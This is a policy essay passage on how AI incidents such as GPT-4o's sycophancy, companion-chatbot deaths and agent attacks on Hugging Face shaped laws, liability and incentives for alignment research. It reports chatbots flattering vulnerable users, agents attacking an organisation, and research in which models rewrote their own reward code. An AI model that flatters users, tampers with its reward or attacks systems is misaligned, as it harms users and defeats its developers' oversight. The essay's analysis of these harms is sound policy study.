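| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Not at first | Consumer-protection law | Not at first | In part | Little until families blamed flattery for deaths |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | A group, but no injured individual | Weak in the US | Yes | No | No new US law |
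| Grok's images, 2026 | Yes | Laws on intimate images and child abuse | Yes | Yes | Investigations; Britain brought a waiting offense into force |
| Companion-chatbot deaths | Yes | Product liability and consumer-protection law | Yes | Yes | State laws and many lawsuits |
| Agent incidents, 2026 | Mainly organizations | Yes, but largely untested | Yes | Yes | Lawsuits and a voluntary accord; no statute traced to them |

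Whether a case had identifiable human victims comes closest to separating the cases that produced new legal duties from the rest. GPT-4o is the most useful comparison because its fault, flattering users, stayed the same while the victims changed. In April 2025 the flattery was mainly an embarrassment, and OpenAI withdrew the update without any new law. Legislators wrote flattery into law only after families had said it contributed to their children's deaths. The victims did not have to be local. Governor Hochul read from a Californian mother's letter when she signed New York's ban.

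An existing legal tool also seems to matter, because families and prosecutors can use it while legislators are still drafting. An organized constituency was not enough, since no chatbot law followed when the Anti-Defamation League, a long-established group that fights antisemitism, condemned Grok's posts. Ready proposals were not enough either, since several bills on advanced AI were available when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

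Six cases cannot settle the matter. Suppose a coin toss decided every yes and no in the four columns. Any one column would then match the outcomes in at least five of the six cases with a probability of 7/64, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of the four columns would do so is

1 − (57/64)⁴ ≈ 37%.

A pattern this neat could therefore easily be luck. The cases also overlap, since Adam Raine used GPT-4o, and someone who did not know the outcome might have judged several entries differently. The agent incidents are only months old, so a statute could still follow.

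### Did legislators simply answer the harm they saw?

A simpler explanation than these theories is that the chatbot failures gave legislators no strong reason to fund alignment research, and that they therefore made no mistake by not funding it. Bing's declaration of love and ChatGPT's flattery showed little about whether an AI system might one day escape human control. The deaths showed, at least by the families' account, that a distressed teenager could talk to a chatbot for months without getting help. A crisis protocol addresses that problem directly, unlike a grant for alignment theory.

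*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives this view some support as good policy. It recommends that agencies concentrate investigations on incident types that are spreading fast or have become endemic without a remedy. It also warns that viral, low-severity cases are overrepresented in the news. Sydney is a clear example of such a case, so by this advice officials were right to leave it alone.

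The idea that officials respond to the harm they see also fits the agent incidents. These did provide evidence about losing control of AI systems, and the states began to ask about alignment only after these incidents.

The harm shown does not alone explain why the strictest rules cover only minors, since several of the deaths that families and attorneys general linked to chatbots were of adults. If legislators had been responding only to that harm, they would have done more for adults with delusions or suicidal thoughts than keep the older notices and crisis protocols. Adults' stronger free-speech rights may explain some of the difference. Schneider and Ingram's theory explains more of it, because the public readily accepts that children need direction and expects adults to choose for themselves.

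The simple explanation also leaves open why neither of the 2026 laws funded a study of flattery and emotional reliance in teenagers. The main trials on these harms did not set out to study teenagers, so even a legislator who cared only about teenagers and had no interest in superintelligence would have had good reason to fund one.

### Why AIDS brought research money

Visible harm has sometimes led to large increases in research funding. American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in June 1981. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, spent a few million dollars on the disease in 1982 and more than $700 million in 1990, by which time AIDS had killed about 100,000 Americans.

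This seems to contradict Schneider and Ingram, because many of the early patients were gay men or drug users, whom much of the public then regarded as deviants. They discuss the case themselves, and argue that a different image became possible once people saw children, hemophiliacs, heterosexuals and the basketball star Magic Johnson as victims too. The timing only partly supports this, because Johnson announced his infection in November 1991, after most of that growth in research spending. Ryan White, a boy with hemophilia whose Indiana school barred him in 1985, fits the timing better.

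Schneider and Ingram's theory offers another explanation for the money, which is that it went to scientists. A politician who did not want to be seen helping gay men could still vote to fund laboratories. Schneider and Ingram note that AIDS prevention programs, which dealt with the people at risk, tended to offer information even where direct resources were needed.

The AIDS epidemic differed from the chatbot failures in several ways that made research a more obvious response. At first nobody knew the cause, and even after scientists found the virus, there was no cure that a legislature could order someone to provide. The people affected also demanded research, because their lives depended on it. The activist group ACT UP, founded in 1987, protested at the NIH in 1990 to demand faster and broader work on treatments. The NIH already had laboratories, reviewers and a way to distribute grants,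 so Congress could increase its budget without building a new institution.

Perhaps most important, no company had made AIDS. When a product causes harm, there is somebody to sue and regulate, and the government can put much of the cost on the maker. Thalidomide was such a product, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 mainly with stricter rules, including a requirement that drugmakers prove that new drugs work. That requirement had little to do with birth defects. It came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been pursuing before the scandal, largely out of concern about drug prices, and the scandal gave him the chance to pass it.

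Companion chatbots resemble thalidomide more than AIDS because companies made them, the best-known victims were young, and reformers had bills ready. The agent incidents have features of both. There are companies to sue, and the states have sued one, but nobody has a reliable method of alignment that a law could require, so research is a more natural response.

The agent incidents have no equivalent of ACT UP. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew that they would probably die without new treatments. Alignment research could benefit everyone, but few people feel that kind of urgency about it. In the voter survey Jain described, even most of those who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct did not name it as one of their top two issues.

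## Whether liability and safety duties pay for alignment research indirectly

Legislators can get research done without paying for it by making a fault so expensive that companies study how to prevent it. On this view, the new penalties in New York and California and the families' lawsuits already support alignment research, even though the money appears in no budget. The money would come from companies trying to avoid the fines, not from the fines themselves.

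Weil (2024), writing about AI in general in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers create risks that fall mostly on other people. If they had to pay for the harm, they would keep spending on prevention until another dollar of it saved less than a dollar of harm. Weil adds that regulators can make companies adopt existing safety practices but have few ways to make anyone look for new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliable. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, has a reason to research new safety practices.

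### What New York's penalty is worth

New York can fine a company up to $25,000 for each violation of its ban on flattering minors, but New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text of the law, does not define a violation. That gap matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose that 200,000 minors in New York use a chatbot, and that the attorney general can prove it flattered 1% of them illegally, ten times each. Suppose also that in any year the company has a 10% chance of having to pay the maximum. Then

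expected penalty = chance of enforcement × number of violations × $25,000

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's design | 1 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Each child it flattered | 2,000 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Each flattering reply | 20,000 | $500 million | $50 million |

Suppose that a team of 20 researchers costs $20 million a year, including computing. Under the first two ways of counting, the team costs more than the penalties it could prevent. Under the third, it pays for itself if it reduces flattery by at least 40%. All of these figures are invented, but readers can put their own into the same formula.

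This comparison still overstates the financial case for research, because the company has cheaper options. Suppose a $2 million filter catches gushing replies before children see them and prevents 90% of the violations. Even with the highest count, the expected penalty falls from $50 million to $5 million. A research team that eliminated all the remaining flattery would then save $5 million and cost $20 million.

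Research makes financial sense only where filters work badly. Filters would probably work worst when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken view on a difficult question, because the filter may not be able to identify the right answer either. But the attorney general would have trouble proving that kind of flattery, so a penalty is least likely in the cases where research would be most useful.

Besides fines, the state can ask a court to take a company's profits from a violation and order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. Losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would hurt a company far more than most fines. However, the obvious way to avoid a destruction order is to keep children's data out of training, which requires no research into flattery.

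An earlier version of the bill seems to have posed a larger threat. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that letting individuals sue, with punitive damages, would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so the chance of a penalty depends largely on that office's budget and priorities.

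### Which kind of liability rewards research?

Weil's argument depends on strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it was careful. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that courts in negligence cases will ask whether a company used "well-established alignment techniques". A company could pass that test by copying its competitors' techniques.

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this view of negligence is too narrow. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use, and he thinks they could treat the release of an AI model the same way. He also looked for AI developers who had defended themselves by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented their model's behavior, but found none. Developers argued instead that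 they had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion in harm, and can choose among three safety programs. The costs and risks below are his, and the totals follow from them:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Program plus company's expected loss | Program plus society's expected loss |
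|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic program, since it can't lose more than it owns. Under negligence, it might choose the advanced program, because its total cost would be $50 million if a jury would accept that program as reasonable care, compared with $60 million for the basic one. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but his numbers don't support that for a company that considers only expected costs. Even certain protection from liability would not be worth $200 million to such a company.

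Bankruptcy matters a great deal for the future systems that alignment researchers worry about, but less for the chatbot suits, which mostly concern harms that a large company could pay for. Weil proposes that juries award extra damages for near misses, cases in which a small harm reveals the risk of a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and injures them, causing $100,000 of harm to each. If the jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, or $20 million per victim.

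Damages of this kind would give companies a strong reason to pay for alignment research, since a better filter on one product would not remove the wider risk. But the punitive award in the example is 200 times the actual harm, and Weil acknowledges that courts resist such multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. A jury would also find it hard to see a potential catastrophe in a chatbot that overpraised a business plan. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would be a more natural case for such damages.

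### What OpenAI did after its first fixes

OpenAI has faced the most lawsuits, so if liability pays for research, the effect should appear there. In May 2025, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, citing its own faulty update. Of its publicly announced steps, this is among the closest to alignment research. The families' suits against OpenAI cannot have prompted it, because the promise came more than three months before the Raines sued.

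Most of the measures that followed the Raines' suit control which users see which content. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from signals such as how old an account is, when its owner is active and any age the owner has given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026). If the user seems to be a minor, or if the system is unsure, ChatGPT reduces exposure to content such as violent role play, depictions of self-harm and extreme dieting. Parents can set quiet hours, manage memory and receive an alert if their child shows signs of acute distress.

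OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on August 18, 2026, announced that the company would automatically place people it believes to be under 18 in a separate version. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. When a student seems to want a shortcut on homework, it suggests working through the problem instead, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with built-in safety tools and parental controls*.

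| Step | Safeguard around the model | Change to training | Research others can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests before release | Yes, if a bad result stops a launch | Yes, if a bad result leads to retraining | Only if OpenAI publishes the tests |
| Parental controls | Yes | No | No |
| Age prediction | Yes | Not of the chatbot itself | Only if OpenAI publishes the method, and then about ages |
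| Special rules for teenagers | Yes, if applied by a filter or system prompt | Yes, if the model learns them in training | The rules themselves, but they don't explain how to make a model follow them |

Other steps are easy to overrate as alignment work. Retiring an old model ends people's exposure to its faults but doesn't explain them. Outsiders can learn more from grant-funded mental-health studies and published counts of users in distress, but mainly about the users rather than the models.

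OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens three weeks before California's governor signed Adam's Law. The law may still have been a cause, because Weil's argument is about the liability that companies expect, and OpenAI could anticipate the bill. Schools and parents are also potential customers for a safer chatbot, and OpenAI presents the product largely as a way to learn. Whatever its motives, the company mostly built the sort of safeguards that the worked example would predict.

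The lawsuits have made testing more valuable as a legal defense. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", as Ramakrishnan recounts. The Raines allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. With more suits likely, OpenAI has good reason to test longer and keep better records. But the tests that help a company most in court are those its product passes, and researchers usually learn less from these than from the tests a model fails.

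### Who pays for research that helps competitors?

A company that discovers how to make models less sycophantic pays for all of the work, but its competitors can copy the result. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies probably do too little exploratory safety research for this reason. They do refine methods they already use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, because small improvements soon appear in their own products. They have less reason to fund research that might fail or whose benefits would be shared by everyone.

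A company can keep its safety research results secret, but then nobody else benefits. Liability makes the research more valuable to each company but doesn't solve this problem. Weil, a leading advocate of liability, accepts this point and suggests that governments pay for alignment research through prizes, subsidies and direct investment, so he does not expect liability to replace public funding.

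The company that pays the penalty may also be unable to do the research. New York's law applies to whoever provides the chatbot to users, which could be a small firm renting a model from OpenAI or Google. That firm can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, but it usually cannot change how the larger company trains the model. It could pay more for a less sycophantic model, though perhaps not enough to fund the research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not receive all the value its spending creates. Competition generally pushes the smaller firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

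The effect of liability also depends on the kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A suicide after months of recorded conversations is at least partly traceable. If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly less willing to apologize, nobody has a claim worth taking to court. Liability will therefore push companies to improve crisis responses more than to study flattery broadly.

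### Can fear of lawsuits make companies know less?

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death cited Google's internal safety research against the company. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of careful investigation may help a company show reasonable care, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Such knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, so a cautious executive might prefer not to investigate.

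This has happened in other industries, including makers of toxic substances. Ramakrishnan worries about it more in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. In 2024 he published an opinion article titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". By 2026 he had concluded that developers need a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts or officials checking that they do it properly.

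*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a related problem in cyber insurance. After an incident, insurers and their customers may find lawyers more useful than safety engineers, and they keep investigators' findings secret to prevent their use as evidence of negligence. Other companies then don't learn from the incident. If AI companies behave the same way, more lawsuits could reduce public knowledge while either increasing or reducing what the companies know internally.

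Strict liability would only partly remove companies' incentive to avoid learning about harms. Evidence of carelessness could still raise the damages, and evidence that a product causes harm would become more costly to the company. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that a developer that loses a case should owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators.

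Another of his suggestions, meant for catastrophic harms, would increase penalties for a developer that failed to use a precaution a comparable competitor already used. This could help good precautions spread, and it might give the leading company a reason to publish a precaution that it can afford more easily than its competitors. But companies might equally agree, openly or not, that none of them should be the first to adopt a new precaution.

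### Audits, insurers and the demand for better tests

Mandatory assessments address deliberate ignorance more directly. Under Adam's Law, a company that allows child users must assess the risks before a major update, whether or not anyone has sued. The company will need ways to measure those risks, and auditors will need ways to check its work. An auditor can spread the cost of developing a good test across several clients, which partly solves the problem of a company paying for research that also helps its competitors.

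Adam's Law also makes it harder for companies to hide failures. Companies must let outsiders report incidents directly to them, and by 2028 the attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints, according to National Law Review. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly recommends a government database to which companies could report anonymously. Researchers could use such reports to find where current tests fail, though the reports would not explain why a model flatters people.

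This demand for measurement could still become a demand for easy tests, since the company chooses and pays for them. A good public benchmark would help, especially if prosecutors began to treat a company's failure to use it as unreasonable. A small grant to build one could have more effect than another fine.

Trout more ambitiously proposes requiring the leading developers to buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a single insurer they own jointly. That insurer would pay for disasters at any of the companies, so it would benefit from safety research whichever company used the results. The American nuclear industry created something like this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant owners set up an institute that inspects plants and conducts research, and their jointly owned insurer requires them to belong to it.

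Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund his article. The history he recounts also suggests that insurance alone does not prevent accidents, since the operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance before theirs. He thinks the right kind of insurer would fund work on controlling untrustworthy agents and testing for dangerous abilities, but not speculative new ways to build AI. His plan would do little about flattery, since it deliberately covers catastrophes, not routine product faults.

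### Does a law for children change the model for adults?

A company can comply with the chatbot laws by adding a system prompt against flattery to children's accounts, and better age checks let it limit that protection to children. Spending on age checks can therefore weaken the company's incentive to fix the underlying model.

Still, maintaining two differently trained models costs money, so a developer that finds a good way to train out sycophancy might as well use it for everyone. This seems most likely for plainly bad answers, such as praise for a budget that leaves out the rent, and less likely for the milder flattery that people enjoy, since Cheng and colleagues found that such flattery makes people more inclined to come back.

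### Would a cure for flattery work on stronger systems?

Even if the laws did get companies to study flattery, the work would matter most to alignment researchers if it also applied to more capable systems. It might, because a chatbot that learns to please its raters and an agent that learns to cheat on a task both earn reward without doing what their developers wanted.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, tested part of this idea by training models on a series of tasks that they could cheat on, beginning with political flattery. In the last task, a model had access to the code that calculated its reward. Models trained only on the earlier tasks rewrote that code well under 1% of the time. Training them not to cheat on the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed the tasks to encourage cheating, so the result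 shows that flattery can be connected to more serious misbehavior, but not that it usually is in commercial products.

A more useful test of the laws' effects would take a method that a company actually uses to reduce flattery, train a model with it using only questions that ordinary raters can judge, and then test the model on questions that only specialists can answer. Suppose flattery fell from 20% to 2% on the ordinary questions but only from 20% to 15% on the specialist ones. The model would mostly have learned to avoid the flattery that raters notice. If flattery fell by about the same amount on both, the method would look much more promising for systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers would need to repeat the test on several generations of models, because a method that works on one may fail on the next.

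New York's law gives companies a reason to run the first half of this experiment, since parents and prosecutors can recognize ordinary flattery. The second half requires expensive specialists, is unlikely to prevent a fine, and would help competitors as much as the company that paid for it. Weil and Trout both support public funding for this kind of research.
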